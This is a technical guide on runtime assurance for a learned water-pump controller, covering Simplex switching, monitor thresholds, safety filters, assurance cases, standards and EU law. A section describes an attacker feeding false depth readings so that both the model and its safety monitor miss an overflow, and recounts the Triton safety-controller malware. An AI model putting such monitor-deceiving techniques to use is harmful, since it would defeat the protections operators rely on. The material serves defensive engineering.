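A model can produce its output on time, with unaltered weights and genuine sensor readings, and still set the wrong speed. This can happen when a storm is heavier than any in the training data, or when the acceptance tests missed a backdoor. Runtime assurance limits the harm by checking a complex controller's behaviour as the system runs and switching to the fallback controller when safety requires it.

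### From Simplex to runtime assurance

The idea is older than learned controllers. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that factories could upgrade control software without stopping production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted a proven improvement to its process. The improvement required only a small change to the PLC programs, but the technician who wrote them had left, and the last attempt to modify them had stopped the whole process.

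The usual protection against faults was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote. This doesn't make upgrades safe, because a new version is outvoted if only a minority of the computers get it, and its bugs affect the plant if a majority do. Simplex lets the old and new controllers give different outputs, as long as both keep the plant within its safety limits.

A Simplex system has four parts:

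- **The advanced controller** normally sets the output. On the pump, this is the learned model.
- **The monitor** watches the plant, the advanced controller's output, or both.
- **The switching rule** defines when the advanced controller loses control and when it may have it back.
- **The fallback controller** keeps the plant safe in the meantime.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the fallback doesn't have to match the advanced controller's abilities. The pump's fixed-speed fallback is good enough as long as it never overfills the tank.

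The same arrangement can supervise a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### What the guarantee requires

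If the fallback can keep the plant safe from its present state, and the monitor always switches to it before that stops being true, Simplex guarantees that the plant stays within its safety limits, whatever the advanced controller does. The maker can therefore retrain the model without repeating the safety proof, though the new model still needs its acceptance tests.

A plant can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time. The monitor therefore has to check whether the plant is in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the fallback can still keep it safe.

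The guarantee depends on several premises, and each can fail:

| Premise | How it could fail on a tank |
|---|---|
| The plant model is correct | Water rises faster than the designers assumed |
| The sensors are trustworthy | The depth sensor reads too low |
| The fallback works | A relay sticks, so the pump keeps running after a stop command |
| Switching happens in time | A flood of network messages delays the monitor |
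| The monitor runs correctly | Malware changes the monitor's threshold |

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. A designer who puts all its parts on one chip needs another defence against faults in the chip.

### When the monitor has to act

The tank used so far fills at only 30 mm a minute, so the monitor has plenty of time. A smaller, taller tank with a more powerful pump shows the calculation better. Suppose that:

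- the water must never rise above 10 m;
- it rises by at most 0.05 m per second;
- the pump takes up to 8 seconds to stop;
- detection and switching take two control cycles of 100 ms, or 0.2 seconds.

Two cycles are necessary because the water may pass the threshold just after a reading. The monitor then detects this up to 100 ms later and needs part of the next cycle to send the stop command.

In the worst case, the water keeps rising at full speed for 8.2 seconds:

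0.05 × (8 + 0.2) = 0.41 m

10 − 0.41 = 9.59 m

The monitor must therefore act by 9.59 m. Without the switching delay, the limit would be 9.60 m, the highest recoverable level at full speed. The 0.01 m difference covers the two cycles. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this as a common technique. The technique shrinks the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long a time step lasts.

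The threshold has to be lower still to allow for sensor error. If the sensor reads 0.05 m too low, the real level is 9.64 m when the monitor receives a reading of 9.59 m, and the water can reach 10.05 m. The designer has to subtract from the threshold the largest possible error, plus the most the water could have risen since the reading was taken.

| Largest sensor error | Age of the reading | Monitor must act at a reading of |
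|---|---|---|
| None | Current | 9.59 m |
| 0.01 m | Current | 9.58 m |
| 0.05 m | Current | 9.54 m |
| 0.10 m | Current | 9.49 m |
| 0.05 m | Up to 2 seconds | 9.44 m |

The same sum for the original tank gives a margin of only 4 mm, so sensor error matters far more there than stopping time.

The calculation also assumes that the level stops rising when the pump stops. If storm water enters by another route, the level will keep rising. The tank then needs an overflow pipe or a drain large enough for that inflow, because a monitor cannot keep the tank safe if its fallback cannot control the level.

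### ASTM F3269

The standards body ASTM has written a practice for runtime assurance in aircraft, F3269. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) is the second edition, and ASTM lists it as active. Its terms apply easily to the tank:

| ASTM's term | Meaning | On the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | A part without the usual evidence of safe design | The learned model |
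| Input manager | Checks data before the monitor and fallback use it | Range, age and consistency checks |
| Safety monitor | Detects danger and chooses who controls the output | The comparison with 9.59 m |
| Switch | Passes on exactly one controller's output | The code that selects which speed to send |
| Recovery function | Provides a safe alternative output | The fallback controller |
| Predefined bound | The limit that the system must never cross | 10 m |
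| Trigger threshold | The earlier limit that starts a recovery | 9.59 m |

Designers must account for every delay between the sensor input and the end of the recovery, so ignoring the pump's 8 seconds would break the standard. They must also work out which situations the protection covers, namely those that a monitor can detect and a recovery function can handle. A high water level meets both conditions, but a burst pipe that empties the tank doesn't, because the fallback can't repair the pipe even if the monitor detects the falling level.

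ASTM also warns against using runtime assurance to excuse a poorly designed complex function. If runtime assurance has to override a model every hour, the developer should fix the model.

The practice mainly addresses drones, and it leaves out the integration of hardware and software. A pump manufacturer can use it as a checklist, but would still have to meet the functional safety standards for industrial equipment.

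### Output limits, switching and safety filters

The simplest protection is a fixed limit on the model's output. If the motor drive never runs the pump above 60% of full speed, and flow is proportional to speed, the water rises by at most 0.03 m per second instead of 0.05. The monitor can then wait until the water reaches 9.75 m. But the limit doesn't depend on the water level, so a pump that runs at 60% for long enough will still overfill the tank.

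Switching does take the level into account, but it takes all control away from the model, even if a slightly lower speed would have been safe.

A safety filter changes the model's output as little as possible. It uses a function *h* that measures the safety margin. The function is positive in a safe state, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. Many filters then apply a control barrier condition. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, use this version for controllers that work in cycles:

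h(next state) ≥ (1 − s) × h(present state), with 0 < s ≤ 1.

In words, the plant may use up at most a fraction *s* of its remaining safety margin in one cycle. The margin can keep shrinking, but it can't become negative. Among the outputs *u* that satisfy this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the model's output, as measured by |u − u_model|.

For the fast tank, a suitable margin is the space that would remain after an emergency stop:

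h = 10 − level − 8.2 × rate of rise.

At 9.2 m and full speed, h is 0.39 m. If s is 0.1, the margin must still be at least 0.351 m after the next cycle. One cycle at full speed raises the water by 0.005 m and leaves a margin of 0.385 m, so the filter doesn't intervene. It first slows the pump when 0.005 m is more than a tenth of the remaining margin:

| s | Level at which the filter starts to slow a pump at full speed |
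|---|---|
| 1 | 9.585 m |
| 0.1 | 9.54 m |
| 0.01 | 9.09 m |

The filter makes early, gentle corrections when *s* is small and later, sharper ones when it is large. These figures are based on a pump that slows steadily on the filter's command, with no sensor error.

For one pump, the filter can calculate the highest permitted speed and send the lower of that and the model's speed. With several pumps and valves, it has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) presents methods with a known maximum number of steps, but cautions that this alone doesn't establish a worst-case execution time. The answer can also become unsafe while the processor is calculating it (Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues, *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, 2026). The extra 0.2 seconds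 in the tank's margin covers that delay.

| | Output limit | Switching | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the model | Caps every output | Removes it from control | Adjusts an unsafe output |
| Information needed | A maximum output | The recoverable states | A prediction of the next state |
| Computing | One comparison | Often a few comparisons | From one short sum to a full optimisation |
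| Main weakness | Ignores the state of the plant | Can be abrupt | May have no safe answer if its prediction is wrong |

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes switching as well suited to devices with few resources. Some switching rules predict the plant's behavior at every step, which gives the advanced controller more freedom, but a small processor may miss deadlines as a result. The tank's rule is a single comparison. For the pump, the best choice is a speed limit in the drive and switching in the controller. A filter is more useful for equipment that a sudden change could damage.

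### What the experiments found

A conventional filter predicts the plant's behaviour with a mathematical model. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead trained filters by trial and error in simulation. They disturbed conventional controllers to produce unsafe commands. The test plants included four connected water tanks and a cart balancing a pole. The percentages are the share of time steps that broke a safety limit.

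| Filter | Four tanks, prolonged full command | Cart, moderate disturbance | Cart, strong disturbance | Operations per step, four tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 23.3% | 97.3% | – |
| Conventional | 0% | 68.1% | No solution | 2,570,000 |
| Learned, ordinary neural network | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 86,700 |
| Learned, built like an optimisation solver | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21,500 |

On the cart, the conventional filter did worse than no filter. Yin and colleagues say this is because it looked only a short way ahead. Its simplified, linear model of a nonlinear machine probably contributed too.

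If the pump's processor performed one operation per clock tick, the conventional filter would take 23 ms and the solver-like one 0.2 ms. But the safety proof for the solver-like filter covers only linear plants and assumes that the calculation runs until it converges, while the fast version stops after a fixed number of steps, such as ten. A maker who relies on the proof therefore has to time the slower version that runs until it converges.

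Designers of learned controllers may also forget to include a limit in the safety filter. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), filtered controllers completed six simulated control tasks without breaking any limit that the filter covered, but they broke limits on speed, angle and rate of change that the designers had left out. Controllers trained with penalties for every limit avoided those violations. Similarly, a filter that prevents overflow won't stop the model from overheating the motor by repeatedly switching it on and off.

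In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) studied the earlier decision of whether a learned controller should run at all. Their method stress-tests each controller in simulation, then approves it, rejects it or leaves a conventional controller in charge. They tested it on a simulated paper mill and on Tennessee Eastman, a standard simulation of a chemical plant.

| Method | Unsafe among the controllers put into use | Episodes run by the fallback |
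|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned controller, no approval test | 29.4% | – |
| Best competing approval test | 8.6% | 20.2% |
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 11.4% |

The remaining 4.4% is too high for approval to replace a monitor. It rose to 7.2% when operating conditions differed by 10% from those assumed, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Repeated recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%.

Their results also show that a conventional fallback can be unsafe. PID control, a standard method that responds to the size, duration and rate of change of an error, failed the same safety test 22.3% of the time. A more cautious method that plans ahead failed 11.2% of the time. The pump's fallback needs its own tests, including under storm conditions and with faulty valves.

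Two groups tested filters outside simulation. Wabersich and colleagues at Bosch ran one on an electric motor drive with a 150-microsecond cycle. They solved the optimisation problem in advance and divided the possible situations into 127 regions, each with a simple formula. The device only had to find the right region and apply its formula, which took at most 28.04 microseconds. The motor's controller was not learned, but a filter's timing needn't depend on where the command comes from.

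In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used neural controllers on a balancing pendulum and a small rover. The neural networks ran under Linux. A hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer into isolated parts, separated them from the monitor and fallback on the same chip. The fallback prevented faults caused by the learned controllers. Neither machine resembles a chemical plant, though, so the industrial evidence for learned controllers still comes mainly from simulation.

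### The cost of needless switching

A cautious monitor can take control so often that the learned model becomes pointless. In one test in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling* (2025), an overly conservative filter intervened continuously and kept the robot within its limits, but the robot performed poorly.

False alarms add to the problem. The pump's monitor makes 864,000 checks a day, so an error rate of one in a million causes almost one false alarm a day. Requiring two high readings in a row takes one more cycle, which lowers the fast tank's threshold by only 5 mm. False alarms would then be thousands of years apart if the errors were independent, but real sensor faults often last for many readings, so the improvement will be smaller.

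The controller could also switch between the model and the fallback several times a second when the water is close to the threshold. To prevent this, the designer can set a lower level for returning to the model. On the fast tank, the fallback might take over at 9.54 m and keep control until the level drops below 9 m. Hobbs and colleagues call this latched switching. If the fallback takes over repeatedly, it should stay in control until an engineer has found the cause.

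Protection need not reduce performance much. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that a sufficiently permissive filter preserves the best possible long-run performance. That result requires an accurate filter, but the experiments used neural approximations without formal guarantees. In the Koopman experiments, the filtered controllers scored higher than penalty-trained ones on all four drone tasks. For the fast tank, the main loss is storage capacity, because the top 0.41 m stays empty in normal use.

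### Plants that are hard to model

The tank's monitor relies on only two numbers, how fast the water can rise and how long the pump takes to stop, but even these can be wrong. If the water rises at 0.06 m per second instead of 0.05, a monitor that acts at 9.59 m lets it reach 10.08 m. The maker should measure the rise with every inflow open, add a margin, and repeat the measurement after any change to the pump or pipes.

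Other machines are much harder to predict. In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026) worked with a 23.2-ton articulated vehicle that has few sensors. A learned controller follows speed commands and handles the vehicle's complicated behaviour, which makes the vehicle and controller together regular enough for a simple formula to predict. A safety filter uses that formula to correct the commands before they reach the controller.

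This makes modelling easier, but the filter's prediction depends on the learned controller behaving as it did in training. If someone alters the controller's weights, the prediction may be wrong too. A plant with this design needs another safeguard after the learned controller, such as limits in the drives.

The fallback may also be too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks made while the system runs can replace that verification. The method prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16s, even though the neural controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. The checks still depend on correctly predicting how the aircraft will move. If nobody can predict a plant well enough to tell which states are recoverable, its owner has no basis for the safety guarantee and should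 keep the learned model in an advisory role.

### An attacker who deceives both the model and the monitor

If an attacker freezes the fast tank's depth reading at 6 m, the model runs the pump at full speed because the tank appears to have plenty of room. The monitor uses the same reading, so it detects no problem. Both programs work as designed, but the tank overflows 80 seconds later.

Consistency checks make this harder. At full speed with little outflow, the water should rise about 0.5 m in ten seconds, so a constant reading is suspicious. ASTM requires such checks on all data that the monitor uses. But an attacker who knows the plant can invent readings that rise at a believable rate and fall again before they reach the threshold.

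The better defence is a sensor that the attacker's false reading doesn't affect. On the tank, this is the float in the separately wired high-level switch. Someone at the site could tamper with both sensors, but an intruder on the network couldn't reach the float.

An attacker can also abuse the protection by sending a false high reading. The monitor then stops the pump, and the town may run out of water, so the tank also needs an independent low-level alarm.

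### Triton and the separation of safety systems

Attackers have already targeted equipment meant to prevent disasters. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia put malware, which researchers named Triton, on the plant's Triconex safety controllers. Schneider Electric makes these controllers to shut down a process when it becomes dangerous. Some of them detected a fault, apparently because the attackers had made a mistake, and shut down the plant, which led to an investigation that uncovered the attack. US prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian government research institute over the attack.

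The Triton attack involved no learned model, but it shows that putting safety functions in a separate device does not fully protect them. The plant's safety controllers were separate, yet the attackers could reach them from an engineering computer on the network. A physical key switch that should have blocked reprogramming was set to allow it. An intruder who has taken over both the control system and the safety controllers can create a dangerous condition and disable the response to it. The threat remains current, since the August 2026 warning about Siemens equipment includes safety controllers among the targets.

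The pump's monitor is useful inside the main controller, where it can respond early and hand over smoothly. The last line of defence has to be separate in every way that an attacker could exploit:

| If both share | One failure can | Separate it with |
|---|---|---|
| A processor | Stop the model and the protection together | A relay or safety controller with its own power supply |
| A signing key | Let a thief replace the software of both | A different key in different hands, or protection without software |
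| A sensor | Deceive both with one false reading | A float switch with its own wiring |
| An engineering computer | Let one intruder reprogram both | A dedicated laptop, and a key switch locked against changes |

The hypervisor that Nesti and colleagues used saves space, weight and power compared with a second computer. It protects the monitor from faults in the neural network's software, but damage to the chip can still affect both the monitor and the network. A float switch and relay are cheap enough that there is little reason to accept this risk on a fixed pump. They also contain no firmware, so nobody can attack them with a stolen key.

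The monitor and the float switch need different thresholds. Suppose the switch also takes 0.2 seconds to respond and the pump again needs 8 seconds to stop. The switch then has to trip by 9.59 m. If the monitor waits for the same level, the switch will cut the power every time the monitor acts. To stop the water before it reaches the float, the monitor has to act by 9.18 m, or by 9.13 m if the sensor can be off by 0.05 m. This leaves more of the tank unused, but each time the float switch trips, staff know that the controller's own protection has failed or that the water rose faster than expected.

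The maker should wire the switch so that a cut cable or a loss of power also stops the pump. A float that has hung in the same place for years may stick, so staff should lift it at planned intervals and check that the motor stops.

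## Assemble the evidence for auditors, customers and regulators

The pump's maker now has test reports, signing logs, timing measurements and a calculated trip level for the high-level switch. An auditor could read them all and still not know whether the pump is fit to supply a town, because each document covers only one narrow question. An assurance case connects them by setting out a claim about the product, the argument for it, the supporting evidence and the remaining doubts.

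### One claim worked through

Take the claim "only approved models can control the pump". The maker first has to define its terms. A model is approved if its hash appears in a signed test report and on the maker's release list. It controls the pump if its speed reaches the motor drive. The argument then rests on four smaller claims, which all have to be true:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
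|---|---|---|
| The maker signs only models that passed their tests | Test reports, the repeated conversion, the signing log with two approvals per release | Poisoned training data could produce a bad model that passes |
| The controller starts only signed, compatible models | Records of the controller rejecting altered, outdated and mismatched files | The chip's start-up code may have an unknown flaw |
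| The model stays unchanged while the pump runs | Tests in which engineers alter a slice and time the alarm | Malware in the firmware could skip the check |
| Nothing else can pose as the model and send speeds | The drive's access rights, and records of it refusing forged commands | Someone inside the cabinet could rewire the drive |

The last column shows that the original claim is too strong. Even with a signed hash for every slice, the repeated checks can leave an altered slice in use for 24 seconds. The maker can defend the claim that "an unapproved model can't set the pump's speed for more than 24 seconds, unless the attacker has a signing key, controls the firmware or has opened the cabinet."

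This version is more useful to the water utility. With the pump at full speed, the water rises 12 mm in 24 seconds, which the tank can tolerate. If an attacker steals a key or installs malicious firmware, the utility has to rely on a separate claim that the high-level switch stops the pump before the tank overflows. Someone inside the cabinet might disable the switch too, so the site also needs a good lock and a door alarm.

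Assurance cases have a poor record when their writers try to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because its writers assumed that an aircraft with such a long service history was safe. The pump's maker should therefore pay someone outside the project to try to refute the argument, and should record both the successful and the failed attempts.

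The assurance case must also identify the exact release it covers. If each piece of evidence includes the hash of the model or firmware it came from, a new model invalidates only the evidence that depends on the old one.

### IEC 62443 for secure development and components

Industrial buyers often ask for certificates to IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems. Part 4-1 covers how a supplier develops and maintains a product, and Part 4-2 covers what the product itself can do. Much of the pump's evidence fits one or both:

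| Evidence | Part 4-1, development | Part 4-2, component |
|---|---|---|
| Threat table | Threat model | – |
| Signing log and key storage | Controls for private keys; file integrity | – |
| Records of rejected updates | Security testing | Support for updates |
| Secure boot tests | Security testing | Integrity of the boot process |
| Locked debug port | Secure design | Control of diagnostic interfaces |
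| Protected Modbus and DNP3 messages | Secure design | Communication integrity |
| Handover to the fallback controller | – | Outputs in a predetermined state after a failure |
| Tests with floods of messages | Security testing | Protection against denial of service |
| Plan for handling reported flaws | Management of security issues; security updates | – |

Part 4-2 has four security levels, and the buyer should ask which one a certificate covers. At level 1, a device has to support updates but doesn't have to check that they are authentic. That check is required from level 2.

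Neither part has requirements for learned models, so an assessor could certify the controller's software without looking at how the maker trained or tested the model. The maker should list the model file and its conversion constants as software in the assessment's scope, and the buyer should check that the certificate includes them.

### IEC 61508 and the high-level switch

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. Its general standard, IEC 61508, grades protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that rarely has to act, SIL 1 means failing on between one in 10 and one in 100 demands, and SIL 2 means failing on between one in 100 and one in 1,000.

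Suppose the controller would overfill the tank once every two years without the high-level switch, and the utility accepts one overflow in 100 years. The switch may then fail on at most one demand in 50, or 0.02, which lies within SIL 1. If a dangerous fault such as a stuck float develops once in 50 years, and staff test the switch every year, the average chance that it fails when needed is about

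0.02 faults per year × 1 year ÷ 2 = 0.01.

Testing it only every five years raises this to 0.05, which is still within SIL 1 but more than twice what the utility can accept. The inspection records are therefore as important to the case as the switch's data sheet. The calculation covers only random faults, so a SIL claim also needs evidence about how the manufacturer designed the equipment. Nor does the calculation cover an attacker, who can choose when to cause a demand. Where malicious action is reasonably foreseeable, IEC 61508 also requires an analysis of security threats.

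Under the standard, the maker also can't claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years, unless it develops the whole controller as a safety system. This limit applies even if the model's test results are perfect.

### What the AI safety documents add

IEC 61508 offers little guidance on learned models. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, provides some of the missing guidance, but because it is a technical report, it contains no requirements for a product to meet.

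The report classifies an AI system partly by its role. The pump's model could fall into three different categories, depending on the design:

| Design | Role of the model |
|---|---|
| The model decides when to stop the pump to prevent an overflow | Part of the safety function |
| The firmware's monitor prevents overflows but shares a chip with the model | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it |
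| A separately wired switch prevents overflows | Outside the safety function and separated from it |

The last design needs the least evidence about the model. The report also sorts AI into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can cover, technology they can cover with extra measures, and technology that nobody yet knows how to show is safe enough. Under this classification, a small frozen network that the maker has tested on all 16.8 million possible inputs is much easier to defend than a large one that keeps learning. The report, like ASTM F3269 for aircraft, discusses using a conventional function to supervise an AI one.

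ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. It was still in draft in 2025, so a maker should check its status in ISO's catalogue before citing it in a contract. A maker can use a draft to guide a design, but certification against it is worth little because the text may still change.

### European Union law

Three EU laws matter most for a device like the pump controller. The dates include the changes that *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* made to the AI Act in July 2026.

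| Law | Products | Who has duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Hardware and software with a data connection | Manufacturers, importers, distributors | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 for the rest |
| Machinery Regulation | Machines and safety components, including software | The same, and anyone who substantially modifies a machine | 20 January 2027; AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
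| AI Act, Annex III | AI safety components in water, gas, heating and electricity supply, among other uses | Providers, who supply the AI, and deployers, who use it | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Annex I | AI safety components in products such as lifts and pressure equipment | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products that connect to a device or network only indirectly, as well as components sold separately, according to Budapest Business Journal's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). It therefore covers a controller that reaches the outside world only through a radio gateway. The utility that buys the controller isn't a manufacturer, but if it is medium-sized or larger, it usually has its own security duties under the EU's NIS2 Directive.

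The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) sets out the reporting deadlines, which are already in force. Suppose the pump's maker learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its update code. It must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a full notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month. These duties also cover products sold before the Act's other requirements apply.

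From December 2027, the maker also has to provide security updates for a stated support period. That period has to reflect how long people are likely to use the product, and it must be at least five years if the product will last that long. A maker that advertises a 20-year controller will struggle to justify five years of updates. The utility should compare the advertised lifetime with the support period before it buys.

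**Machinery Regulation.** A pump and its motor together are a machine. A controller sold by itself is generally covered only if it is a safety component. Machinery that reaches the market before 20 January 2027 must meet the 2006 directive instead, as Baker McKenzie (2025) explains.

The new rules treat security as part of machine safety. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* highlights the requirement that manufacturers design in "protection against corruption". A machine has to identify the software it needs to run safely, keep evidence of any interference with it, and keep a five-year log of safety software uploaded after sale. The pump's signed releases and update records supply most of this. According to IBF Solutions, manufacturers complained that prEN 50742, a planned standard for protection against corruption, was late. Industry groups asked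 for a postponement, but the January date has not moved.

An independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This wording is narrower than the description given by Nemko, a certification company, which says the rule covers any AI that performs a safety function. It is debatable whether a frozen model counts as self-evolving. The pump's maker does not have to settle this question because a float and a relay perform the safety function.

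The July amendments moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements. The European Commission will instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Eurogip, a French workplace safety body, concludes that machine makers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

As the text stands, an AI safety component in a pump that supplies a town seems to remain directly under the AI Act. The exemption covers AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, but Annex III lists safety components in water supply as a separate category.

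Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The pump's model is intended only for automation or better performance, which the preamble says is not a safety function. But its failure could flood a site, so it might still qualify under the second condition. The maker's best argument against this is that the high-level switch prevents that harm. The switch's test records would then be legal evidence as well as engineering evidence.

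If the model does count as high-risk, pumps of a type already on the market by 2 December 2027 stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The regulation is unclear on whether retraining the weights of an unchanged network is a significant change, which matters to a maker that releases two models a year. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, which could include those in a town's own water department, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed significantly.

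A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements is also deemed to meet the AI Act's security requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers them. However, most of the detailed technical standards for high-risk AI were still in development in October 2026, when the European Parliament updated its timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The timeline lists one published standard, on quality management.

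### What the joint guidance asks for

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is more specific about industrial equipment than the AI Act, but it is voluntary and creates no legal duties. It also notes that current international AI standards mostly address office IT. Some of its recommendations belong in a supplier's contract and others in the owner's procedures:

| Recommendation | Who acts | What it could mean for the pump |
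|---|---|---|
| Disclose embedded AI and where its models come from | Supplier | The model's bill of materials, and a statement that it runs without an internet connection |
| Let the operator disable AI features | Supplier | A setting that leaves the fallback controller in charge |
| Disclose signs that the AI may act inappropriately | Supplier | A contract that sets a deadline for telling customers |
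| State how the supplier may use plant data | Both | No training on the town's readings without permission |
| Keep people involved in critical decisions | Owner | Staff approve the water limits and can stop the pump |
| Set thresholds for returning to non-AI control | Owner | Written limits, such as three late answers in a minute |
| Plan how to bypass a failed AI system | Owner | A practised switch to the fallback controller and to manual operation |

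The setting that disables the model needs its own protection, because an attacker could use it to waste electricity or to prepare an attack on the fallback. The utility should also disable the model occasionally to check that the pump still runs properly without it.

The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial settings, partly because it can invent plausible but false information. A language model could summarise the pump's alarms for an operator, but it shouldn't decide whether to reset the high-level switch. The agencies are also wary of AI in general making critical decisions by itself, so using a smaller network instead wouldn't remove their objection.

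They also want owners to log AI decisions for later investigation. Recording three one-byte readings and a one-byte speed in each of ten cycles a second takes 40 bytes a second, about 4% of one pump's link. Fifty pumps would need 2,000 bytes a second, more than twice what a shared channel can carry. Logging one cycle in ten reduces the total to 200 bytes a second, and each controller can save every cycle from a short period around each alarm.

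### Fast security fixes and slow recertification

A security fix can become urgent overnight, but a safety assessor may need months to review it. Under IEC 61508, the maker must analyse the effect of every modification to a safety function and repeat the affected tests. If the pump's overflow protection were part of the main firmware, the utility might have to choose between firmware with a known flaw and firmware the assessor has not approved.

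The simplest way out is to keep the certified part small and separate. The high-level switch contains no software, so a fix to the radio code can't change it. The maker can also agree with the assessor in advance on what each kind of change requires:

| Change | Work before release |
|---|---|
| New signing key | Test that old and new files behave as planned |
| Security fix in the radio code | Repeat security and timing tests; confirm that the control code is identical |
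| Retrained model | Repeat all acceptance tests; estimate how often the high-level switch will trip |
| New threshold in the firmware's monitor | Recalculate the stopping distance; assessor's review if the safety case relies on the monitor |
| More powerful pump | Recalculate the switch's trip level; full safety review |

A model update can still raise the risk of overflow, even if the switch is separate and unchanged. The earlier calculation assumed that the switch has to act once every two years. If a retrained model keeps the tank fuller and trips the switch once a year, the expected overflow rate doubles to one in 100 years, which uses up the utility's whole margin. With three trips a year, the design no longer meets its target.

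Under both the EU Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, a change that the manufacturer foresaw and assessed at the start is generally not a substantial modification. The pump's maker could describe its retraining process in the original technical file, with the permitted network structure, speed limits and tests. A utility that installs someone else's model cannot rely on such a plan. If that model makes the machine more dangerous and requires new protective measures, the utility may take on the manufacturer's duties. Festo, an automation supplier, also lists companies that modify machines among those with obligations.

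The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to separate security updates from new features where technically feasible, which also shortens reviews. According to its preamble, automatic updates may be unsuitable in industrial settings because they can interrupt operations. Intertek, a testing company, advises machine makers to start a safety case now and to consider how software and AI updates could affect compliance.

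Until a fix is approved, the owner can block attackers' access to the flaw. In *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, Lee (2026) recommends dividing the network, monitoring it closely and filtering known attacks. Lee works for Cisco, which sells firewalls and so stands to gain from this advice, but it suits the pump, where closing an unneeded port takes minutes. The assurance case should record who is responsible for each measure and when it ends, so that a temporary block doesn't become permanent unnoticed.

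### The cost of equipment that can't be patched

Some controllers will never get a fix, because the supplier has closed or the chip has no room for new code. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition addressed them on 17 November 2026 in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report to US policymakers that draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure companies, government and the security field. Its 18 recommendations include protection for unpatchable equipment and more funding for operators that can't afford security, according to a 2026 article on the website The IT Nerd, *New report urges stronger OT security*.

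Claroty, Forescout, Honeywell, Nozomi Networks and Tenable founded the coalition in 2022, and all of them sell security products or services for industrial networks. They would benefit from the spending it proposes, so a utility should get its own estimates before accepting the case for any particular product.

Surveys suggest that cost is only one reason companies keep old systems. When TXOne Networks, another security supplier, asked European companies what stops them replacing these systems, 54% cited compatibility with other old equipment, 38% cited cost and 35% cited the risk of downtime. In TechTarget's *51% of European OT firms hit by legacy Windows cyberattacks* (2026), 55% of 550 industrial security professionals said that protecting old systems costs less than replacing them. But 51% of the organisations had suffered an incident involving old Windows systems in the previous year,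 so the cheaper choice often left them exposed. These figures mainly describe Windows computers in plants, whereas a small controller may be cheaper to buy but harder to reach.

John Strand, who owns a security company, told The IT Nerd that the coalition's advice is good but 15 to 20 years late. He argued that some old systems can't be isolated from the network without disrupting the service they support, so standards need to give their owners steps they can realistically take. His objection also applies to Lee's advice. Before a utility promises an auditor that it will isolate an old controller, it should test whether the pump it controls still works with the controller isolated.

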